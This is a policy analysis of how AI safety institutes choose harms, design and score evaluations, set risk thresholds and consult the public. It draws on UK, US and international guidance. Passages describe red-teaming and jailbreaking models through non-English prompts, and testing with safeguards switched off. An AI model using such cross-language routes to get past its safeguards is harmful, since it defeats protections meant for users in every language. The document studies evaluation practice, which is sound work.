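Peter Kyle gave his reasons in a speech published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He argued that its staff were scientists, not politicians, so they should not decide what counted as bias or discrimination and should study the most serious emerging risks, such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI that undermines human control. He also argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, so better security would help innovation.

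The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the objections the same day. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the government was leaving unaddressed a range of harms it had promised to tackle, and that it was unclear whether anyone else would tackle them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared the government would leave decisions about AI training data to the largest internet platforms.

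The government also played down the change. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. This is hard to reconcile with the career-advice study, or with what Rishi Sunak promised as prime minister in 2023. The Independent quotes him as saying the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

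Kyle was right that unelected scientists have no special authority to say what discrimination is. Part of the career-advice study went beyond Parliament's definition of discrimination, because the Equality Act 2010 protects sex but not social class. However, the institute could have reported the gap and left others to judge it. In the same way, it can measure a model's hacking skill without deciding how much hacking the country should tolerate. Kyle was happy for scientists to keep studying hacking, even though they have no special authority over that decision either.

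He argued more convincingly that a specialist institute should concentrate on the most serious risks. Ministers are entitled to set priorities, and he announced this one openly. But neither the speech nor the press release explained why biased advice was less serious than fraud, or who would test for biased advice instead, so Birtwistle's complaint about this gap was fair.

### Measuring the right thing

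After choosing a harm, evaluators must choose a risk model for it. In one account of an attack on a clinic, an amateur buys a stolen password and an AI model coaches him through the rest of the break-in. In another, a skilled gang has the model attack the network on its own. Testers would measure how well the model teaches a beginner in the first case, and how far it gets without help in the second. A model could do badly on the second test and still be a serious danger to clinics by helping amateurs.

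The test must then measure what its developers say it measures, which is called construct validity. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman for US CAISI, gives the example of people claiming that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark shows only that it answers maths problems accurately. Hacking tests have the same problem. In a typical exercise, someone has planted a weakness for the model to find. A real clinic may have no such weakness, or a member of staff may notice the attack and disconnect the system.

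Many benchmarks fall short of this standard. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 experts to review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. They found recurring faults in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The review covered academic benchmarks, so it does not show that the institutes' private tests have the same faults. But evaluators often start from academic benchmarks, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to begin by surveying public benchmarks.

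In its best-practice guidance of July 2026, the Network sets out how evaluators should guard against these faults. They should first decide why they are running a test, because a test for comparing two models may be useless for assessing the risk of misuse. They should then define what they are measuring, say what they have left out, and separate skills that the test might otherwise mix up. If a hacking test has long and confusing instructions, for example, a low score may show only that the model failed to follow them. Evaluators should also explain why the tasks are relevant to real life and compare the test with others on the same subject.

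According to the guidance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. It requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have both internal validity (the result is not an accident of how the evaluators ran the test) and external validity (the result holds in real conditions).

Evaluation criteria and benchmarks are mostly technical standards, but they involve value judgements whenever people disagree about what the thing being measured means. In a benchmark for "harmlessness", for example, a model that refuses to discuss suicide may seem harmless to one evaluator, while another thinks it has failed a person who needed help. More data on refusals would not settle which of them is right, so evaluators should publish their definition and the reasons for it.

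### Choosing tasks and a fair comparison

The Network bases much of its advice on NIST AI 800-2, the American draft guide to automated benchmarks. When evaluators consider using an existing benchmark, it asks them to:

- read some of the questions, and record what the benchmark claims to measure and how accurate that claim is
- decide whether it measures the property directly, measures something related, or predicts an outcome in the real world
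- check that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard for the models being compared
- check that there are enough questions, that they are varied, and that they have probably not leaked into training data
- consider the cost, and whether others have reported results on the same benchmark.

The third check rules out "saturated" benchmarks, on which all the best models score so highly that the results no longer separate them.

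Following NIST, the Network also wants evaluators to run tests in a way that is comparable across models, close to real use and affordable. These aims conflict. Giving every model the same prompt looks fair, but the prompt may suit one model and confuse another. The guidance recommends marking every model's answers in the same way and letting the prompts vary when the purpose is to measure the best each model can do. That is a sensible compromise, although an evaluator with little money will still have to decide which aim to sacrifice.

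Automation can also distort the choice of tasks, because evaluators drift towards those that a machine can mark. A computer can easily check whether a model has retrieved a hidden file from a practice network, but not whether the model's advice would have guided a beginner through a break-in. An automated test of the danger to clinics would therefore tend to measure the skilled gang's use of the model and neglect the amateur's, even if nobody had decided that gangs mattered more. The Network recognises this problem and tells evaluators to choose automated marking deliberately and check a sample of the marks against human judgement.

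The Network points out that, without a baseline such as human performance, nobody can say whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. How much a model appears to help depends heavily on which baseline the evaluators choose. In an invented example, beginners complete 5% of the steps in a practice attack unaided, 15% with a search engine, 30% with a model already on sale, and 35% with the new model. The new model adds 30 percentage points compared with working unaided, 20 compared with using a search engine, and 5 compared with using the existing model.

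The best baseline depends on the decision. A minister deciding whether to delay the new model should care most about the 5 points, since a delay would leave the older model on sale. One deciding whether to pay for better security at clinics needs to know about all 30. If the baseline is always the latest rival, ten releases in a row could each add 5 points without any single evaluation looking alarming.

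### How hard to try, and how to mark the result

Testers trying to draw out a model's best performance can mislead themselves by adjusting their prompts until the model does well on a particular set of questions. The Network recommends dividing the questions into three non-overlapping groups, with a handful for exploration, 70–80% for refining prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final test. These proportions are only a starting point, because the important thing is to have enough questions in each group.

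This prevents one kind of error but doesn't tell the testers when to stop refining. An afternoon of testing might show what a casual attacker could get out of a model, but would reveal little about what a criminal group could get with several months to work on it. Testers also have to choose whether to leave the model's safeguards on, which shows what an ordinary user can get, or turn them off to see what would happen if someone found a way round them. An institute that reports only the result with safeguards on is assuming that they will hold.

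Scoring involves a similar choice. The Network gives the example of a company that uses AI to sift job applications. The company may prefer high recall, so that it misses few strong candidates, or high precision, so that it interviews few weak ones. According to the guidance, the choice depends on the company's objectives. An institute looking for dangerous answers can favour high recall, which catches nearly all of them but raises some false alarms, or high precision, which raises few false alarms but misses some dangerous answers. A developer is likely to be more concerned about false alarms, while a clinic is likely to be more concerned about missed dangerous answers.

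The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of passing if evaluators require at least one success in ten tries, but only about a one in 7,000 chance if they require success in most of the ten. The first requirement is the right one for a criminal who can try again without penalty and can tell when an attempt has worked, while the second suits a hospital that needs software to work reliably.

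Evaluators also have to decide whether to report a model's average performance or its worst. The guidance suggests the average for typical use and the worst case for assessing risk. An institute could often publish both.

### Whose languages count

An institute that tests models only in English has decided, perhaps without noticing, whose safety it will check. A person may get past a model's safeguards by asking in another language, and someone in Nairobi who uses a model in Kiswahili may have less protection than someone in London who uses it in English.

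Members of the Network ran a joint exercise to test how well models followed safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders of the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants. The United States is the only Network member not listed.

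The participants described the results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreak attempts. Both people and a language model marked the answers.

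Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated marking varied with the language and the type of harm. An institute that relied on automated marking alone could therefore report that a model was safe in Telugu when the marker had misread the answers. Because the exercise covered only two models, it is better evidence about how to test than about how safe models are in general.

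Translating the same questions makes results comparable across languages, but it also carries over the original writers' idea of what is dangerous. A scam that relies on mobile-phone payments in Kenya will not appear in the translated test if the original writers did not think of it. The participants concluded that translations should be adapted to local culture, which would help but would make scores harder to compare between languages.

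### How much evidence is enough

The administrator's original complaint, about the threshold, is an instance of a problem that philosophers of science have long argued about. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

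Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which argued that scientists run this risk throughout their work, as well as when they announce a conclusion. One of her examples was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of the rats' livers on different occasions disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting a doubtful slide as cancer raises the risk of a false alarm, while counting it as healthy raises the risk of missing a real danger. Someone marking an AI model's half-correct instructions for a cyber-attack faces the same choice.

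Douglas argued that values can properly affect how much evidence a scientist demands but must not take the place of evidence. For example, an evaluator may demand more evidence before reassuring people, but must not report a danger in order to bring the institute more money.

The following illustration shows how values affect the threshold. Suppose a government must either restrict a model or leave it alone, and the evaluators think there is a probability *p* that it is hazardous. A needless restriction costs F, a missed hazard costs M, and a correct decision costs nothing. If the government restricts the model, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × F, because the restriction is needless only if there is no hazard. If it leaves the model alone, its expected cost is *p* × M. Restriction is therefore the better choice when:

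*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × F, which is the same as *p* > F / (F + M).

If a missed hazard is nine times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold for restricting a model is a hazard probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Suppose the evaluators put the probability of a hazard at 5%, and two officials both accept the science behind that estimate. The official who thinks a missed hazard is nine times as bad should leave the model alone, and the one who thinks it is 99 times as bad should restrict it.

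The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that restriction works, that the government has only two options, and that one scale can measure both a developer's lost sales and a patient's cancelled operation. It also adds up the losses regardless of who bears them. The developer and its customers bear most of F, while M may fall on people who have never heard of the model.

An institute needs less evidence to justify a milder measure. If it could detect the hazard with a further test that imposes a loss of 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 1%, even when M is only 9. If the hazard has a 5% probability, further testing is worthwhile but a restriction is not. An institute should therefore attach each threshold to a particular action, because a score that justifies another month of tests may not justify withdrawing a product.

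Statistical conventions depend on the same kind of judgement. In the earlier example, evaluators could not use a score of 55% on 100 questions to rule out a danger at the 60% threshold, because the score's 95% confidence interval extended above 60%. If they had required only 80% confidence that the true figure was below the threshold, the model would have passed, because the upper limit would have been about 59%. The 95% level reflects researchers' view of how often they are willing to be wrong, though they use it so often that it can look like a fact about statistics.

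### Leaving the decision to someone else

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses. Other people, who know what is at stake, should then decide what to do. UK AISI similarly says that it provides evidence and is not responsible for decisions to release a model.

This is a good rule where an institute can follow it, but it can't remove every value judgement. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that probability as correct, and needs enough evidence to do so. Douglas's point about the rat slides also applies, since evaluators make many judgements before they have a number to report. They can also rarely give a probability of harm, because they usually have a test score and an argument about what it means.

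Institutes can still make it easier to see where the science ends and the value judgement begins. In the illustration, a 5% probability justifies restriction only if a missed hazard is more than 19 times as bad as a needless restriction, because (1 − 0.05) / 0.05 is 19. An institute could publish that threshold without judging whether a missed hazard is really that much worse. If it gave an uncertain probability as a range of 2% to 10%, the threshold would range from 49 down to 9. Ministers would then have to say openly whether they thought a missed hazard was bad enough to justify restriction, and MPs could ask them why.

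The institute's directors left a value judgement to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, when they wrote to him in November 2026. They said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported. Someone who fears a catastrophe will treat that lack of evidence as a reason to act at once, while someone who worries more about holding back a useful technology will want evidence of danger first. Burnham chose to act, which was his decision to make, but the science in the letter did not require it.

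### What guidance and standards leave open

The Network's guidance barely addresses decisions of this kind. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it leaves open where a threshold should lie. It also leaves out how to build new tests and how to measure what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A technical guide can reasonably omit these topics, but an institute could follow all of the advice and still test for the wrong harms or set a threshold that most people would reject.

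The British government wants to go beyond guidance. In September 2026 the Prime Minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, said the institute would work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but was not trying to impose requirements on developers. That month Britain and Canada agreed to develop standards that each country could recognise and to identify priorities for common international ones, according to the text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

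At the end of November, IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that the institute was expected to publish proposed international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The institute does not appear to have published them by 3 December, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in an interview carried by Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*, described the standards as work Britain still had to do with India and other countries.

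It matters which countries write the standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could do so. The first is the 11 original signatories of the Seoul Declaration on AI, among them Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU. The paper rates this group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, because it includes so few countries. The second group would add China, and the paper rates it in the middle on speed and legitimacy. The third is a committee of the established international standards bodies, with members such as Brazil, Egypt and India. It rates high on legitimacy but low on expertise and speed. These bodies typically revise their standards only every five years, which is slow for AI.

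The paper suggests that the first group should set safety thresholds, because thresholds reflect a group's values and how much risk it will accept. Countries with similar values would agree more quickly, but this would give the decisions that depend most on values to the group with the weakest claim to speak for everyone else. Kenya was not among the 11 signatories, and its hospitals will have to accept whatever level of risk the signatories choose.

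The G20 is a better forum in this respect, since it includes India, China, Brazil and the African Union, though its members will find it harder to agree. They could start with technical questions, such as how to report uncertainty, how to choose a baseline and what records to keep. Each government could then set its own thresholds and publish its reasons, including how much worse it thinks a missed hazard would be than a needless restriction. The thresholds would differ between countries, but an administrator who disagreed with one would know which judgement to challenge.

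## How to involve outside experts and affected people

The hospital administrator would have had less reason to complain about the threshold if the testers had asked people like her before they set it. An institute that wants to do this should take five steps, in order:

1. Decide which choices are open, and say which are not.
2. Identify who is affected by each open choice.
3. Choose a method of consultation that suits the choice.
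4. Publish reasons for accepting or rejecting what people said.
5. Provide a way to reopen the decision later.

If the institute starts at the third step by booking a room and inviting people, it may find that they want to discuss something it has no power to change.

### What is open, and who is affected

On 13 September 2024, leaders and staff of the US AI Safety Institute, as US CAISI was then called, attended a listening session at a research centre in Princeton. Alondra Nelson and her colleague Christine Custis chaired the session, which was meant to gather views on benchmarks, risk assessment and testing before the Network's first meeting that November.

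The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) lists 15 participating organisations, including universities, research groups, and institutes from Senegal and South Africa. Their representatives said a lot about testing, including that outsiders should be able to find out whether developers changed their models after a test. They also asked the American institute to clarify its mission and to study harms that AI was already causing, such as biased language models and failures in systems that run water supplies.

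The published summary records no reply, and it is hard to find anything that changed as a result of the session. In 2025 the Department of Commerce gave the American institute a new name and purpose, which took it further from the broad range of harms participants had in mind. The staff at the session could not have prevented that, but they could have told participants at the start which questions staff had the power to decide, and written back about those afterwards.

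Similarly, UK AISI could let the public influence which kinds of cyber-attack it studies, which baseline it uses and when it would raise an alarm. Ministers removed bias from its remit, so it could not let the public restore it.

The institute can work through its risk model to identify whom these choices affect. If criminals might use an AI model to break into clinics' computers, the people at risk include the clinics' staff and patients, and the contractors who maintain the computers. A needless restriction would hurt the developer, its customers, and a security firm that uses the AI model to find weaknesses before criminals do. Some of these people live abroad.

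### Which method suits which choice

The table matches four methods to the choices that they suit best.

| Choice | Method | Who takes part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the test measure what it claims to? | Expert review | Specialists in the subject and in measurement, with security clearance if necessary | Specialists may share the same blind spots |
| What should a draft standard say? | Written consultation | Anyone with the time to read it and reply | Companies have the most time |
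| Where should the threshold lie? | Citizens' panel | A cross-section of the public, who hear from experts and affected people | Whoever briefs the panel can steer it |
| Does the test work in other cultures? | Red-teaming in several countries | People who know the local languages and customs | Results are hard to compare between countries |

### Expert review

An institute should ask specialists whether a virology test measures skill at virology, because most people cannot judge this. It may need a wider range of specialists than it expects. Participants in the American listening session wanted anthropologists and linguists to help design tests, because a tester who misses a nuance in a language may also miss a way to jailbreak the model in that language.

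Groups that represent affected people can contribute technical evidence too. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organisation, tried out NIST AI 800-2, the draft guide to automated benchmarks, by testing whether several language models showed racial bias when they recommended houses to buyers.

NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) explains that NFHA scored answers automatically, but people who checked the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompts that the scoring had missed. It also warns that a test can stop working if a company withdraws the model used to mark the answers. Both are practical points about test validity from an organisation that an institute might have invited only to talk about fairness.

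Expert advice also goes out of date. Manheim and colleagues point out that a safety standard suited to ChatGPT when it was released in 2022 would have been completely inadequate by the end of 2023. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, 2024) therefore propose that the EU set up a permanent group of vetted independent researchers to keep its evaluation standards up to date. They suggest placing it within either the scientific panel or the advisory forum that the AI Act creates. The panel seems better suited to questions of test validity because its members must be independent of AI developers. The forum includes industry and civil society, so it is better placed to discuss whose risks a standard neglects.

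The United States already has a different type of permanent body. In 2024 NIST launched a consortium to help develop measurement standards for AI safety. It grew from about 200 members to more than 280, including state and local governments, charities, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and told it to focus on measurement, innovation and adoption.

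It is hard to say what the consortium has achieved, because NIST has not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports. Later in 2026 one of the consortium's task groups gave feedback on federal guidance about incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Outsiders still have no easy way to find out what the task group said or whether anyone took its advice.

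To join the consortium, an organisation must be able to contribute expertise, products, data or models. That rule is sensible for a group that builds tests together, but it favours AI companies, and a patients' association might struggle to meet it. An institute with a consortium like this still needs another way to hear from the people at risk.

### Written consultation

NIST accepted comments on AI 800-2 for 60 days, until the end of March 2026. It invited everyone to respond, especially organisations that run evaluations and people who use the results, such as procurement specialists.

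Seventeen other civil society groups signed the Alliance's letter. The signatories argued that the highest-stakes decisions were in the first part of the guide, on what to measure and why. If evaluators got that part wrong, they said, a well-run test could miss the worst harms. They wanted evaluators to test for discrimination when a system would be used in fields such as lending, health care or criminal justice. Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to treat reliability as an aim in its own right, because they thought accuracy alone was not enough.

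These responses are public because the respondents posted them. NIST said at the outset that it did not plan to publish the comments, although people might be able to obtain them through disclosure rules. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have issued a reply or a final version. The Network had already based much of its July guidance on the draft, so the draft was influencing practice in other countries before outsiders could tell whether the consultation had changed it.

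NIST had done better with AI 800-1, its guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models. More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, and NIST published a second draft in January 2025. Alongside it, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* listed the main changes, including new appendices on cyber-attacks and on chemical and biological risks, and more advice for developers of open models.

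Two of the organisations that commented were pleased with the new draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, found several of its themes in the draft and called it a "marked improvement" (CDT, 2025). The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. Organisations like to tell their supporters that they have influence, and NIST listed the changes without identifying who asked for each one. But anyone can compare the two drafts and see that the text changed.

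NIST could easily be more open about who responds to its consultations. When it revised a recent cybersecurity standard, it posted every comment with the sender's name and the date, including those from Google and the US Navy, and warned people to leave out anything they wanted to keep private. Readers could see whether companies had dominated the consultation. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another NIST consultation, which opened on 24 November 2026, on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people to do things. Comments close on 22 February, so NIST still has time to promise to publish a reply.

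An institute can consult once on a standard and then use it in every test until the next revision. This addresses an objection that developers and ministers may raise, that consultation takes too long. Consulting on each model would take too long, because the American executive order allows the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release, and people had twice that long to comment on AI 800-2.

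### When companies have more time than everyone else

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice tells developers how to comply with the AI Act, including how to evaluate their most capable models. Few documents about AI testing have involved so many people in their drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and national officials, joined the opening meeting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups, which produced three public drafts before the final version.

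The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, and the Commission published it on 10 July. Ten weeks is a modest delay for a document of this importance, and some of it may have been due more to politics than to the number of participants.

The imbalance between participants was more serious. Developers attended separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants relied on written comments and large online meetings. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access. The Commission had reason to meet developers separately, since they would have to follow the code and knew what was practical, but they also had the most to gain from weaker rules.

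Early drafts of the code listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the main risks that developers had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they might consider, and it did not return to the main list in the final code. Civil society groups objected. Company influence may not explain the change, because some experts also thought the code should concentrate on catastrophes. But participants could not see what developers had said in their workshops, so they could not rule it out.

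An institute can reduce this problem fairly cheaply by publishing a note of every meeting with a developer about a draft standard, offering affected groups the same number of meetings, and paying small organisations for their time. A similar suggestion from the American listening session was that governments consider incentives for civil society to respond. Counting responses is a poor way to weigh them, because a large company can pay several trade associations to make the same point.

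### Citizens' panels

Written consultation can't show how much risk the public would accept, because respondents are self-selected. In a citizens' panel, a few dozen ordinary people take time to learn about a question, then give recommendations and reasons. *Patient and public involvement* compares the members to a criminal jury. Ideally, they arrive without a settled view, so they can offset the doctors, companies and patient groups who have their own interests.

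By the same reasoning, a panel cannot replace the people affected. The administrator has a strong interest in the security of clinics and should testify before the panel.

Choosing the members takes some care. Suppose an institute picks 40 people at random, and 5% of the population belongs to a group with a particular stake in the question, such as people with a serious long-term illness. On average, two members will come from that group. But each member has a 95% chance of not belonging to it, so the chance that the panel includes nobody from the group is:

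0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

There is about a 40% chance that the panel includes at most one member of the group. If the panel should include five separate groups of this size, it will miss at least one about half the time.

Organisers stratify their panels, dividing the population by characteristics such as age, region and health and filling a fixed number of places from each group. They may give a small group more places than its share of the population, because one person can find it hard to speak for everyone in the same position.

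A panel of 40, even if stratified, is too small to measure public opinion precisely, so its members' reasons are more useful than their vote. If 24 of the 40 wanted a stricter threshold, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the public who agree would run from about 45% to 74%, assuming a random sample.

Ordinary people can help set the threshold for an AI test, even if they know little about AI, if the institute asks them the right question. In the earlier illustration, the threshold depended on how much worse a missed hazard was than a needless restriction. Few people could put a number on that if asked outright, but they could compare cases. For instance, the institute could ask how many needless one-month delays to new models they would accept to prevent one wave of break-ins at clinics.

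Someone whose limit is 19 delays thinks the break-ins are 19 times as bad as a delay. The matching threshold is a hazard probability of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Someone whose limit is nine would set it at 10%. The panel would not need to see a secret test to give these answers, and the institute could report their range and the arguments behind them. Ministers could then decide within that range or explain why they had gone outside it.

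### What happened to NICE's Citizens Council

Britain has tried this in health care. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether medical treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service. According to *NICE and Fair*, the institute acknowledged early on that it and its committees had "no particular legitimacy to determine the social values" of the people the service treats. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public.

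A minister told Parliament that a specialist company had advertised for applicants, then used random selection and telephone interviews to find a mix of ages, ethnic backgrounds and regions (Hansard (2002)). The members had therefore all chosen to apply. They were to receive £150 a day for two three-day meetings a year, or £27,000 a year for the whole council, before the cost of organising the meetings. UK AISI could afford many times that amount.

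Patients' representatives called NICE's citizens council a "toothless tiger" (Gulland, 2002, *NICE proposals for citizens council condemned by patients*). It could only advise, and it had no say over individual treatments. Excluding individual treatments was sensible, because 30 people meeting twice a year could not have mastered the evidence on every drug. NICE set them general moral questions to discuss, and they reported to its board.

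The council helped NICE develop ethical principles for its decisions, which the board published in 2005. The first edition contained 13 principles that encouraged or discouraged particular value judgements. An AI institute could similarly use a panel to decide how cautious its thresholds should be before it knows which model will come close to them.

The council's last listed report dates from November 2015, and *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* found no evidence that it had met since. NICE's chair was still describing its work in the present tense in March 2016 (Haslam, 2016, in *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements*).

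NICE does not seem to have given a reason, but two developments probably contributed. It had been giving its committees increasingly specific rules for ethically difficult cases, such as treatments for terminally ill people. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* says that these rules limited the committees' room for judgement, so they had less use for general principles of the kind the council had helped to write. NICE had also revised its document on social values in ways that made it less important.

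In December 2020 NICE proposed a more flexible replacement, NICE Listens, which recruits a new group of people for each topic. NICE says it has consulted 28 people about health inequalities, 23 about the environment and 56 about which topics it should study first. The last group attended five workshops of two or three hours each over four weeks. Murray and Shah's *Focusing On What Matters Most* (2025) describes how they ranked criteria, took part in role-play and weighed aims against each other with specialists on hand. NICE used the findings in the framework it now uses to choose topics.

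This is a better design in some respects, since new members have not had years to absorb the organisation's way of thinking. But NICE decides when to consult and what to ask, so it can avoid awkward subjects. An AI institute that copied the approach should commit to holding at least one panel a year and let affected groups propose the questions. If it stops holding panels, it should have to explain why publicly.

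### Red-teaming in several countries

If a model's safeguards fail in Thai, a panel in London will not discover it without people who know the language and can recognise a harmful answer.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, organised a challenge of this kind in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. The challenge brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, including India, Indonesia, Japan and Vietnam. More than 300 other people took part online. They tried to get four language models to produce culturally biased answers, in English and in their own languages.

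The participants found many stereotypes about gender, ethnicity and nationality, and more of the successful attempts were in Asian languages than in English. The totals also depend on how much effort people put into each language, so they do not prove that the models were safer in English. Red-teaming of this kind is better at finding problems than at measuring how common they are.

The challenge let people outside the large AI companies' home countries help decide what counted as a harmful answer, which a translated test would not have done. The organisers published a report in February 2025 and intended to use the results to help build automated tests for the region. It is less clear whether any of the developers changed a model as a result.

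The organisers chose bias as the subject of the test before participants joined. An institute that wants to know which dangers matter most in Indonesia has to ask Indonesians before it writes the brief. It should also share the results with them, because otherwise it is using them as unpaid testers.

### Replying, and changing course later

People who take part in a consultation that changes nothing have wasted their time. Worse, the institute can cite their participation as a reason for others to accept its standards. The best protection is for the institute to publish a reply listing the main points people made, whether it accepted each one, and why.

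In a reply about the clinic test, the institute might accept a request to simulate attacks on small networks and say it will do so from the next round. It might reject a demand to test every model in 50 languages, explaining that it can afford only ten and how it picked them. If asked to study biased medical advice, it might pass the request to ministers, who control its remit. An institute may reject most requests if it has good reasons. But if it has held five consultations and cannot name anything that changed as a result, they should no longer count in its favour.

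The institute also needs a way to revise its decision, since the models and people's views of them will change. It could review each standard every year, or sooner after a serious incident or if someone produces evidence that a threshold is wrong. The administrator should be able to ask for a review and get an answer by a fixed date from someone who did not set the threshold.

### Whom the public wants to judge AI safety

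Surveys suggest that many people want someone independent to judge AI. In late 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed about 4,000 adults in Britain. When asked who should make sure AI is used safely, 41% chose an independent regulator, the most common answer. Younger people were more willing to leave it to the companies that develop AI, which 43% of those aged 18 to 24 chose, compared with 17% of people over 55.

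In a later survey by the same two institutes, published in 2025, 88% of respondents thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk to the public. Gallup found in 2025 that 72% of US adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, far more than wanted the government or the companies to do it.

These are quick answers from people who may never have heard of a government institute, and they can't replace the views of a panel that has spent several days on the question. They also don't show what respondents would count as independent. No developer owns UK AISI, but it is part of a government department and relies on developers' goodwill to see their unreleased models.

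## Checking the evaluator's dependence on companies and governments

An institute can favour a developer without reporting anything false. Suppose a company gives UK AISI access to a model for three working days before launch. The model has several weaknesses, and testers find one every five working days on average. If they find weaknesses at random, their chance of finding none is e^(−3/5), or about 55%, in three days and e^(−15/5), or about 5%, in 15 days. The testers may truthfully report that they found nothing in three days, but the company made that result far more likely by keeping the test short.

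Time is one of six ways a company or government can influence an honest evaluation. The table lists a suggested check for each.

| Route | How it can affect an honest evaluation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer shares its safer models, or a different version from the one it sells | Keep a log of every model requested, offered and refused, and show it to a committee of MPs; retest the version on sale |
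| Time | The testers stop before they find much | Report the days and staff hours spent; agree a minimum in advance |
| Staff | Testers give a former or future employer the benefit of the doubt | Keep them off that company's models for a fixed period; make them sell their shares in developers |
| Funding | The institute studies what its funder wants studied | Set the budget for several years; let nobody cut it over a particular finding |
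| Publication | A developer or minister delays an awkward finding or trims it | Fix the date and contents beforehand; give the testers the final say on the text, apart from stated security cuts |
| Comparison | The choice of rival makes a model look good or bad | Choose the rivals and benchmarks before testing, and lodge the list with an outsider |

The staffing check is the hardest to apply. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that UK AISI recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few people outside the large companies had the skills it needed, and there is no public evidence that any former employer got an easier test. A ban on hiring from developers would protect the institute's independence but make its tests worse. Keeping researchers off evaluations of their last employer's models for a year or two would harm the tests much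 less.

UK AISI began with £100 million of public money, so dependence on company funding is less of a worry. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that industry might have to pay for AI regulation through fees or levies, as drug and financial firms do for theirs. A levy fixed by law would be fairly safe, but if each developer negotiated a fee for each test, AISI would need to please the companies it evaluates.

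### What developers decide

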